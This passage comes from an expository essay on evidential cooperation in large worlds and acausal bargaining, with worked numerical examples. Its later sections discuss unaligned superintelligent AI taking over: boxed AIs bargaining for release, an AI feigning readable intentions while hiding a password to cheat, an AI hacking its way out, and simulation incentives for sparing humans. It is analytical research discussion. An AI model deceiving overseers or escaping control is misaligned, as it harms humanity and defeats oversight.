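Finally, helping other agents must not set back an agent's own goals too much. Oesterheld imagines someone who wants only to reduce suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 to her, or help build a happy society that makes art and does science, which is worth 100 to agents with other values. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world full of interesting things and suffering. More art would add little there, but she could relieve a lot of suffering while giving up little art. If the two reason alike, each has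 evidential grounds to do what the other would want.

A causal decision theorist will see no reason to do any of this, because nothing Ann does affects the art lover. The FAQ replies with an argument by MacAskill and colleagues that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should weigh how much is at stake under each. Suppose that by helping, Ann loses one unit of what she wants if causal decision theory is right and gains 50,000 units if evidential decision theory is right. Even if she gives the evidential theory only a 5% chance, helping is worth 0.05 × 50,000 − 0.95 × 1, or about 2,499 units. The FAQ concedes that someone who is nearly certain of causal decision theory can reasonably refuse to act on a theory she finds absurd just because the stakes would be enormous if it were right.

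### Paperclips for staples

The suffering reducer and the art lover face different choices, so it isn't obvious which of their acts correspond. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Lukas Finnveden suggests that their acts can correspond at a more abstract level. Each agent looks for a joint plan that everyone expects to be better than pursuing their own values separately, and then does her part. Following this procedure is evidence that similar agents follow it too, even if their parts are very different.

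In Finnveden's main example, Ann wants only paperclips to exist and Ben wants only staples. Where Ann lives, a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Where Ben lives, both cost $6. Ann can make six staples by giving up one paperclip, and Ben can make one paperclip by giving up one staple. Ann thinks Ben is 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate if she cooperates, and Ben thinks the same about Ann, so Δ is 0.1 for both.

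Let *k* be the number of paperclips Ben makes for each one Ann gives up:

Ann expects to gain if 0.1 × *k* > 1

Ben expects to gain if 0.1 × 6 > *k*

Ann needs *k* to be above 10 and Ben needs it to be below 0.6, so they can't agree on a deal. Finnveden's general test multiplies the two conditions together, which removes *k*. If leverage means how much an agent can give the other per unit of their own loss, a deal is possible when:

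Δ(Ann on Ben) × Δ(Ben on Ann) × Ann's leverage × Ben's leverage > 1

Here the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06. Suppose instead that Ann can pay $1 to give Ben $5, Ben can send Ann any amount, and both values of Δ are 0.5. The product is now 1.25. Both expect to gain if Ben sends between $2 and $2.50, and at $2.33 each expects to gain about 17 cents.

#### The other paperclip makers

Now suppose there are a million agents like Ann and a million like Ben. Ann thinks that if she cooperates, each staple maker is 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate, and each of the other paperclip makers, who resemble her more closely, is 20 points more likely to. She doesn't want the other paperclip makers to cooperate, since each one that does gives up a paperclip. Ben has the same worry about the other staple makers.

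ECL has a downside that is easy to miss. If *k* is 2.5, Ann gives up one paperclip herself and expects 250,000 more from the staple makers. But her cooperation is also evidence that the other paperclip makers will produce 200,000 fewer, so the expected net gain is about 50,000. The table ignores Ann's and Ben's own output, which is tiny by comparison.

| Paperclips per staple maker (*k*) | Expected change in paperclips, for Ann | Expected change in staples, for Ben |
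|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100,000 | +400,000 |
| 2 | 0 | +200,000 |
| 2.5 | +50,000 | +100,000 |
| 3 | +100,000 | 0 |
| 4 | +200,000 | −200,000 |

Both expect to gain if *k* is between 2 and 3. The test now divides each agent's influence on the other kind by their influence on their own kind:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.2) × 6 = 1.5

A deal is possible because the product is above 1. With only two agents, Ann gave up her paperclip for certain in return for a small chance of getting any back. With millions of agents, nearly all her losses and gains come through correlations, so weak correlations reduce both. If every Δ in the example were a thousand times smaller, the product would still be 1.5.

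The number of agents of each kind cancels out too. If there were ten times as many paperclip makers, each staple maker would have to make ten times as many paperclips to keep the deal fair. But both kinds have to agree on how many of each there are. Finnveden points out that they may not, because each agent can reasonably take its own existence as evidence that its kind is common.

Ann can see that there are fewer paperclips where she lives, but she will never see the extra ones elsewhere. In Oesterheld's example, the people harmed are those nearby whose suffering the suffering reducer would otherwise have relieved, and they never agreed to the deal.

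#### Small chances and infinite sums

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* denies that weak correlations lead to Pascal's mugging, the mistake of letting a tiny chance of a huge payoff decide everything. In an illustration it borrows from Oesterheld, a box holds a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, so it almost certainly contains many blue balls. Likewise, if Ann has a small and independent chance of influencing each of a huge number of agents, she can be confident of influencing many of them. She is gambling on a small chance only if she probably influences either nearly all of them or none.

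Another problem is that a simple sum can't show that cooperating is better if the universe is infinite. If infinitely many agents with Ann's values each gain $1, their total gain is infinite, but it is also infinite if each gains $10. The FAQ answers that this problem affects every attempt to do good in an infinite universe, and that several proposed ways of comparing infinite totals rank the $10 above the $1. That seems fair, although ECL depends on a large universe more than most plans do.

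### How much a compromise gains

Johannes Treutlein gives a more general condition in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. He sorts agents into types, each with its own values and circumstances. A compromise α benefits an agent of type *t*, compared with a default β in which everyone pursues their own values, if:

V(*t*, *t*, α) − V(*t*, *t*, β) + (*n* − 1) × Σ P(*s* | *t*) × [V(*s*, *t*, α) − V(*s*, *t*, β)] ≥ 0

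- V(*s*, *t*, α) is how much one agent of type *s* contributes to the goals of type *t* by doing its part of α.
- *n* is the number of agents.
- P(*s* | *t*) is the probability that any other agent is of type *s*, according to an agent of type *t*.
- The sum runs over all types *s*, including *t* itself.

The condition has to hold for every type that takes part. The difference before the sum is what Ann's compromise costs in her own region, and when *n* is huge it hardly matters. The sum covers everyone else. It includes the other agents of Ann's type, so the hidden price appears here too. With two types and a very large *n*, Ann gains if:

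P(Ben's type | Ann's type) × gain from each agent of Ben's type ≥ P(Ann's type | Ann's type) × loss from each agent of Ann's type

If each agent of Ben's type contributes 3 more to Ann's goals by compromising, and each agent of her own type contributes 1 less, she gains as long as she thinks more than a quarter of agents are of Ben's type.

The condition assumes that everyone does their part and that the agents' contributions add up, so it works for someone who wants to maximize total happiness but not average happiness. Treutlein also considers agents who don't decide as Ann does and would ignore the compromise whatever she did. Ann should count each type only to the extent that she expects its members to share her way of deciding. If she doubts this equally for both types, the doubts cancel out. If she mainly doubts it for Ben's type, she expects to get less help but lose just as much.

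#### Diminishing returns

Compromise can benefit agents even if none of them is better than the others at producing anything. In one of Treutlein's examples, Ann has 10 units of resources and Ben has 5. Every unit spent on Ann's goal, in either region, is worth 1 to her. Spending on Ben's goal has diminishing returns within each region, where *x* units are worth √(2*x*) to him. If each spends everything on their own goal, Ann gets 10 and Ben gets about 3.16. If Ann instead spends 2 units on Ben's goal and Ben spends 3 on hers, Ann gets 8 + 3 = 11 and Ben gets 2 + 2 = 4.

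The gains shrink as each type becomes less confident that the other exists. Treutlein models two equally placed types that can each spend resources on either goal, and uses the Nash bargaining solution as the compromise. Here are the gains over pursuing one's own goal, worked out from his formulas:

| Each type's probability that another agent is of the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units | Logarithmic returns, a billion units |
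|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

With square-root returns, the gains fall roughly with the square of the probability. Stuart Armstrong had noticed this earlier and called it a double decrease. When Ann thinks agents of Ben's type are rarer, she expects help from fewer of them, and each of them also spends less on her goal. At a probability of 10%, each type spends only 1.2% of its resources on the other's goal. With logarithmic returns, each spends 10%, because the first few units spent on a neglected goal do so much good. Ann's gains from unlikely partners therefore depend heavily on how quickly returns diminish, which is hard to know for the values of agents she has never met.

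### Agreeing without talking

Distant agents also have to choose a compromise without discussing it. Oesterheld argues that they should all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values, because otherwise they would waste some of the possible gains. Suppose Ann can add 3 to Ben's goal by giving up 1 of her own, while Ben can add only 1 to Ann's goal for each 1 he gives up. If Ann gives up 1 and Ben gives up 2, both end up 1 better off. Such improvements run out only when both can trade one goal for the other at the same rate, and maximising a common sum brings them to that point.

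They still need to agree on the weights. One approach is to rescale everyone's values first, for example so that each agent's values vary by the same amount across the possible outcomes. Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than if they hadn't taken part. He prefers to choose an outcome by a rule from bargaining theory, such as the Nash solution. Nobody actually bargains, but separate agents might all arrive at a simple rule based on plausible principles. They could also easily arrive at different rules, like the last section's two agents with different bargaining formulas.

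Game theory does little to narrow the choice. Spohn's dependency equilibria include any compromise that every type expects to be at least as good as the default. This includes the Nash solution, but also many unfair compromises and some based on threats. In one of Treutlein's examples, a player gets 2.5 from a compromise based on threats, although she would get 3 if both players did the best they could for themselves. She accepts 2.5 because she believes that refusing would be evidence that the other player carries out his threat. Treutlein doubts that threats matter much in ECL, since nobody in ECL makes them.

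#### Leaving someone out

Agents may also prefer to compromise with only some of the others. In another of Treutlein's examples, Ann and Ben each choose between three projects. Ann's own project is worth 5 to her and Ben's is worth 5 to him, and each also produces 5 for Carol as a by-product. Either of them can instead work on a project worth 4 each to Ann and Ben and nothing to Carol, or on one worth 3 each to Ann and Ben and 6 to Carol. Carol can only produce 5 for herself.

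| What Ann and Ben both do | Ann | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue their own projects | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Compromise with each other | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Compromise with Carol too | 6 | 6 | 17 |

The three-way compromise is better for everyone than working alone, but Ann and Ben can get 8 each by leaving Carol out. No combination of projects gives them 8 each and Carol at least 15. So if Carol insists on at least the 15 she would get if everyone worked alone, no compromise is stable. Treutlein takes this as a strong reason not to use the outcome where everyone works alone as the baseline. He proves that in games like this a stable compromise always exists if each player's baseline takes into account that the others could team up without her.

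Finnveden describes a similar game and suggests how someone in Carol's position might respond. She could assume that Ann and Ben will cooperate whatever she does, and help them anyway, because her help would be evidence that they will compensate her. He isn't sure she could reasonably believe this.

### Do correlated agents share our values?

The most serious objection to acting on ECL is that Ann may have much less influence on agents with other values than on agents who share hers. In the paperclip example, the ratio of the first influence to the second is one half. If the ratio were the same for both kinds of agent but below about 0.41, no deal would be possible. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values, and doubts that ECL should guide what humans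 do.

Jim Buhler made a similar case in a 2023 essay that he says doesn't necessarily reflect his current views. He argues that two agents' decisions are correlated only if they have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have seen similar evidence. Ann after lunch is far more likely to match Ann before lunch than to match a randomly chosen alien who also accepts Hofstadter's argument. Animals that look and behave alike usually do so because they share ancestors, and Buhler thinks agents who decide alike usually have a common origin too. A common origin also shapes what agents want, so those who decide as Ann does probably share her values. She can't predict the values of any who don't, so if she tries to help them, she is more likely to waste her effort than to gain from it.

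Buhler also stresses that these correlations are fragile. Ann's mood, or who explained the argument to her, might change her decision. This fragility also weakens her correlation with agents who share her values, so it is a problem for ECL only if it weakens her correlation with other agents more.

Soares's stag-hunt example suggests the reply that agents need only share the reasoning that determines this choice. Different species might arrive at the same short argument because it is correct, or because agents who reason well tend to succeed. This is plausible for simple arithmetic but less so for ECL, since human philosophers who have read the same books still disagree about whether to cooperate with an exact copy.

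Larger gains could also make up for weaker correlations. In Oesterheld's example, the suffering reducer can contribute 100 units to other values for each unit she gives up. If the art lover can do the same, the leverages multiply to 10,000, and a deal is possible if both ratios are above 1 in 100. If each can identify what the other wants only one time in ten, and otherwise achieves nothing for them, the product falls to 100 and the ratios must be above 1 in 10. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about distant agents' values by studying how evolution and culture shape values. He also recommends policies that many kinds of agent might welcome, such as promoting cooperation and moral reflection. But he made up the 100-to-1 figure for a thought experiment, and nobody has measured the ratios.

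#### A commitment to help

Another difficulty is that distant agents have very different options. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* mentions unpublished work arguing that this alone makes ECL irrelevant. The FAQ answers that distant agents may all face the same abstract choice of whether to commit to serving the combined values of the agents they cooperate with. By committing, Ann would get evidence that others commit too, even if she ends up making staples while they relieve suffering.

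But Ann's intention to help doesn't bind her. When the time comes to make staples, she will have to decide again, in circumstances that few other agents share. That decision may be evidence only about agents in very similar circumstances, who are also more likely to share her values. If she would change her mind then, her earlier intention wasn't a commitment, so it is weak evidence about agents who did commit.

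### Correlations that nobody can check

Soto, who warned that updateless agents can also end up in commitment races, worries that estimates of Δ can't be fully checked. To estimate Δ, Ann has to judge how likely Ben is to cooperate if she does and how likely he is to cooperate if she doesn't. She will either cooperate or not, so at most one of these estimates can ever be checked against what Ben does. Two agents could therefore agree about everything that can be checked and still disagree about how strongly they are correlated.

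Suppose Ann is considering a commitment that she thinks Ben might like. Using her usual methods, she predicts that he would probably respond badly, so she doesn't make it. Ben, using his own methods, predicts that he would probably have responded by cooperating. They both lose, but neither sees evidence of a mistake because the situation they disagreed about never arises, so they could go on missing such chances indefinitely.

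Neighbours could escape this trap by occasionally cooperating at random and watching what happened, but distant agents never see the result. If Ann and a colleague disagree about how strongly she is correlated with Ben, they can test their prediction methods on other questions whose answers they can check, and trust the more successful method. She can't settle a disagreement with Ben that way, because they can't compare results. Perhaps very capable agents would all end up with similar methods anyway, but nothing guarantees this.

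Finnveden's test shows which disagreements would matter. Suppose Ben thinks that all his correlations are ten times weaker than in the original example. His influence on paperclip makers falls to 0.01 and his influence on other staple makers to 0.02, so the product is still 1.5. If only that first estimate is ten times lower, the product falls to 0.15 and no deal is possible. Even when a deal is possible, Ann and Ben have to guess each other's estimates to work out their own parts in it.

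### Paying to learn about a correlation

Since so much depends on these estimates, an evidential decision theorist might want to improve them before she acts. Finnveden concludes in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that she should gather such evidence if doing so takes few enough resources and the evidence could change whether a deal is worthwhile. But she has to avoid learning too much. Finnveden notes in *Implications of ECL* that people who follow evidential decision theory can only influence what they haven't yet learned about, so information can reduce their influence.

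Whose influence she investigates also matters. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Ann believes that she influences only Ben, Ben believes that he influences only Carol, and Carol believes that she influences only Ann. Each influence, Δ, is 0.5. Ann should pay Carol, who can influence her, because that is evidence that Ben pays Ann. She expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, even though Carol pays her nothing. If Ann instead paid Ben, whom she can influence, that would be evidence that Ben pays Carol, which doesn't benefit Ann.

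Now suppose each of these three influences is independently either complete or absent, with equal probability, and anyone can pay 10 cents to find out about one of them. Each person chooses a policy before learning anything, and nobody observes or predicts the others' choices. If Ann adopts a policy, she expects Ben to adopt the matching one whenever she influences him.

| Ann's policy | What she expects to pay | What she expects to receive | Expected gain |
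|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay Carol | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Find out whether she influences Ben, and pay Carol only if so | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Find out whether Carol influences her, and pay Carol only if so | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Ann probably does better to check whether Carol influences her than to check whether she influences Ben, even though influencing Ben is her only reason to pay. If she checks her influence on Ben, he will probably check his influence on Carol, and half the time he will find that he has none and keep his dollar. If she checks whether Carol influences her, Ben's matching policy is to check whether Ann influences him and to pay her whenever she does.

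## A weak agent hoping for a share from a strong one

Distant agents who reason alike might compromise because each has something the others want. Some people hope that similar reasoning would protect a party with almost nothing to offer. Their example is humanity after it has built an unaligned superintelligent AI, one that doesn't share human values and might, for instance, want only paperclips. They suggest that if the AI followed FDT, it might still leave humans a few stars or galaxies, because FDT agents cooperate with each other.

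Soares wrote his essay about the rock with "cooperate" written on it to dispel this hope. In another example from the essay, someone offers an FDT agent the two boxes from Newcomb's problem, but filled the opaque one or left it empty without predicting the agent's choice. The agent takes both boxes, because it leaves the thousand dollars only when the million depends on that choice. Similarly, an AI that wants paperclips cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only if that gets it more paperclips.

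### Humans with a key

Suppose humans have locked the AI in a secure box. If they release it, it will control the whole reachable universe, and it can either give them half or keep everything. The humans seem to have something to trade, since the AI gets nothing while it stays in the box. But what they receive depends on how they decide whether to release it:

| When humans release the AI | AI's average share if it would give them half | AI's average share if it would keep everything | What humans get from an FDT agent |
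|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 50% | 100% | Nothing |
| On a coin toss | 25% | 50% | Nothing |
| 60% of the time if it would share, 40% if it wouldn't | 30% | 40% | Nothing |
| Only if it would share | 50% | 0% | Half, if they release it |

In the first two rows, the humans' choice doesn't depend on the AI's, so the AI loses half its winnings by sharing and gains nothing. In the third row it depends too weakly. If the AI would have to give up a fraction *f* of the universe, sharing is better for it when:

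Δ > *f* × P(release | it would share)

Here Δ is how much more likely humans are to release the AI if it would share than if it wouldn't. In the third row Δ is 0.2, but it would have to be above 0.3.

Soares warns against deciding whether to release an AI by estimating the expected share. Suppose someone inspects the AI, estimates a 50% chance that it will hand over half the universe, and releases it because an expected quarter of the universe is better than waiting for a worse AI. That person would also have released every treacherous AI that looked the same. A FairBot would release the AI only after proving that it would share, but humans don't understand large neural networks well enough to prove what one will do years later.

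The AI would gain by making its intentions readable, but it would gain more by only pretending to. Soares imagines an AI that hides a password in a part of its mind that humans can't interpret. It cooperates with anyone who can find the password, possibly including alien superintelligences, and cheats everyone else. He concludes that people who could verify that an AI would keep its bargain could probably use the same understanding to build an AI that helped them without a bargain.

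Even perceptive humans might face competition from another AI. One of Soares's readers imagines that the AI in the box wants paperclips and that a rival laboratory will soon carelessly release one that wants staples. The humans demand half the universe in exchange for releasing the first AI. It can instead stay in its box, provided that the second AI, once free, makes 75% of the universe into paperclips and the rest into staples. The first AI then gets 75% instead of 50%, the second gets 25% instead of nothing, and the humans get nothing. This requires the two AIs to predict each other as accurately as programs that can read each other's code. That is a strong assumption, but no stronger than the one behind the humans' bargain.

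Soares doesn't expect matters to get this far. He thinks a superintelligent AI would simply manipulate or hack its way out of the box.

### Asking for very little

Ryan Greenblatt objected that Soares had mostly argued about requests for half the universe, while the serious question was whether an AI would spend perhaps a millionth or a trillionth of its resources on the people already alive. By the formula above, a smaller request can succeed with a weaker correlation. Soares considers a single star system, which he estimates is about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. If humans were otherwise sure to release the AI, a Δ just above 10⁻²⁴ would be enough.

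Soares replies that a superintelligence could rule out even that much. Being that confident takes about as much evidence as seeing how 80 coin tosses land, and the AI could get it by studying records of what the humans examined and finding that they never looked in the right place. Humans would be more likely to release a friendly AI than a hostile one, but that doesn't help, because this AI cares only whether their decision about this very program depended on what it would later do.

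In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another of Soares's posts, Paul Christiano argues that it is also quite possible an AI would spare humans because it cares about them slightly. He estimates that humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want, and that a trillionth of an AI's resources might be enough to leave humanity a decent future. He sees little pressure in training to remove such a small concern, and thinks that humans, the only intelligent minds we have observed, are some evidence that other minds would have it too.

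The AI would use its own resources for this, and no correlation is involved, so it would be ordinary generosity rather than a free lunch. Soares doubts that the generosity would take a form people wanted. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. An AI might likewise prefer improving humans to leaving them alone. Christiano answers that someone who is trying to help will normally try something else when they see that the recipients hate the help. Another commenter asks why an AI with a trace of human kindness wouldn't also have a trace of the human enjoyment of power or of an enemy's suffering. The commenter might rather die than find out. Christiano grants that an AI could care about people in harmful ways. He claims only that complete indifference is far from certain, and he still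 puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

### Payment from worlds where humans succeeded

Humans who have lost control of their world to an AI have nothing left to offer in exchange for being spared, but humans in other branches of history might. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches, and in some of them people may build an AI that serves them. Those people could make paperclips for a paperclip-maximizing AI that would have spared Earth in the branches where it won.

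Suppose humans succeed in a share *q* of the branches and the AI takes over in the rest. Sparing humanity costs the AI one planet, and successful humans will pay *N* planets if they work out that it would have done so. An updateless AI that values every planet equally spares Earth when:

*q* × *N* > 1 − *q*

| Share of branches where humans succeed | Planets they must pay to make sparing Earth worthwhile |
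|---|---|
| 50% | More than 1 |
| 10% | More than 9 |
| 1% | More than 99 |
| One in a million | About a million |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | About 38 sextillion |

Soares suggested the last row. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance without believing that it succeeds in 20% of branches, because the outcome may already be practically settled, even though no one knows which way. If success required 75 more quantum events to go humanity's way, each with even odds, everything the survivors owned would hardly be enough to buy back one star.

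In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) answers that the branches needn't have split off recently, because civilizations that parted from ours 200 years ago could also reward the AI for sparing us. He and Greenblatt also argue that if the remaining chance were really so tiny, nobody's efforts to make AI safe could change it by more than that tiny amount, and Soares might as well buy mosquito nets instead of working on AI safety. Soares says that he works for the worlds where people can still change the outcome. He also thinks that 75 lucky events would very likely have been enough 50 years ago, when they could still have changed who was born.

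But people in earlier branches care less about us and have far more lost worlds to rescue. Soares adds that they would have trouble telling real civilizations from ones they had only imagined, so they might spend most of their resources on civilizations that never existed.

In *Logical Decision Theories*, Noosphere89 (2022) tries to avoid the calculation by supposing that the universe is infinite. Infinitely many humans would then face infinitely many unaligned AIs, which supposedly makes the two sides equal. A commenter replies that dividing one infinity by another gives no definite answer, and that a sensible way of weighting the two sides could still leave humans much poorer than the AIs.

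#### Would the winners pay?

The successful humans would give up planets they could have filled with happy people. Matolcsi admits this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible and would be trading ten planets for one. He favours the deal because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he thinks a small minority with that attitude would have enough resources to carry out the whole scheme.

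An AI that spares Earth could lose more than the planet itself, since turning Earth into a factory might be the fastest way to expand into space. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about a five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of range. If rival civilizations are expanding too, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than a hundred-millionth. If 10% of branches succeed, the winners would have to hand over nine times that fraction, or about one part in 11 million of what they own.

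Matolcsi wanted to promise the payment now, in case he lost interest once he was safe. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless choice, told him that such a promise wouldn't bind anyone, just as an adult wouldn't spend a fortune on comics because he swore to as a child. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep the promise if it cost only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Dai wasn't persuaded, because people who can turn every extra planet into something they value may care about small fractions much more than we do.

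This is a problem for both the AI and the humans, because the AI has to predict whether the winners will hand over the share they offered. If it thinks there is an even chance that they will, they have to offer twice as much as if it were certain.

### An AI that might be in a simulation

Matolcsi's full proposal gives the AI a more direct reason to be merciful. The successful humans simulate many civilizations like ours at the moment when an unaligned AI takes over. If the simulated AI protects its humans, and changes its own code so that it always will, the simulators tell it about the simulation and give it ten real planets. If it harms them, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a computer to live on.

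An AI that has just taken over can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Let *p* be its probability that it is:

Value of sparing humans = 10*p* − (1 − *p*) planets

Sparing the humans is better when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the AI is outside, it loses one planet and the humans keep Earth.

This argument doesn't require the AI to follow FDT. Within a simulation, sparing humans causes the reward, so a causal decision theorist has a reason to do it. This is useful because agents whose decision theory recommends cooperation won't necessarily acquire more resources and become common, as *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes. Matolcsi also thinks the first AI to take over could reason much as causal decision theorists do. He accepts that for an updateless AI, only the total reward matters, not the number of simulations.

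The humans have to reward the AI with resources from worlds where they won without its help, not with whatever it leaves them. In Soares's example, the AI gives humans half the universe, and they promise to use 1% of the universe to make paperclips for it. By accepting, the AI would end up with 51% instead of 100%.

The AI must also find this test more likely than others. Soares asks why simulators wouldn't reward it for being good at pursuing its own goals, or for making corkscrews. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of a civilization like ours are the obvious people to simulate it, and that they would probably favour humans. Soares also expects the AI to notice when it is in the real world, because it could get enough computing power to solve certain enormous problems only there. Matolcsi's rules are meant to prevent this by requiring the AI to commit before it can run such checks.

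One commenter points out that an AI that wins could also run simulations, creating many young AIs in the same position and rewarding those that ignore humans. This would make ruthlessness seem safer. Matolcsi answers that the AI would have to offer larger rewards than the humans do. Some people would give up many planets to save one Earth, whereas an AI that values all planets equally wouldn't give up more than one planet to gain one. His reply works only if humans win often enough for their larger rewards to matter.

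### Norms that many civilizations might share

Critch, who studied programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, thinks bargains between two distant civilizations are the wrong focus. Each civilization could instead work out which norms most others would accept. It could do this without simulating them, because short arguments, as in Löb's theorem, can replace an endless chain of predictions. Critch calls the resulting agreement *acausal normalcy*. He expects it to include respect for boundaries, such as skin, fences and national borders, which outsiders should cross only with consent. An AI that followed this norm would leave Earth to humans.

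The AI would give up what it could have taken, which would be worthwhile only if other civilizations refused to deal with agents that prey on the weak. The example of the rock with "cooperate" written on it shows how many would have to refuse. Suppose an FDT agent plays the dollar game against many opponents. A share *r* of them are rocks, which always give, and the rest give only to agents that would give to a rock. If the agent gives to everybody, it gains $2 a game. If it keeps its dollar against rocks, it gains $3 from each rock and $0 from each of the others, since neither side gives in those games. Its average gain is then $3*r*. Giving to rocks is therefore better when *r* is below two thirds.

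Soares accepts this reasoning but thinks few of the agents an AI might deal with would punish it for exploiting humans, and that those few couldn't offer it enough to make up for giving up half a universe. They would need to offer far less to protect a single planet. Even so, Critch strongly suspects that an AI wouldn't discover and follow these norms automatically, and he doesn't present them as a solution to the danger.

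It is also hard to know what the norms would be. If most civilizations lose control to the AIs they build, as one of Critch's readers suspects, unaligned AIs might have the most influence on the norms. Another reader suggests that distant civilizations could detest logarithmic spirals for reasons we can't guess. The same reader notes that an AI with little to fear from others has less reason to be nice to them, and that humans may already be violating the norms by how they treat animals.
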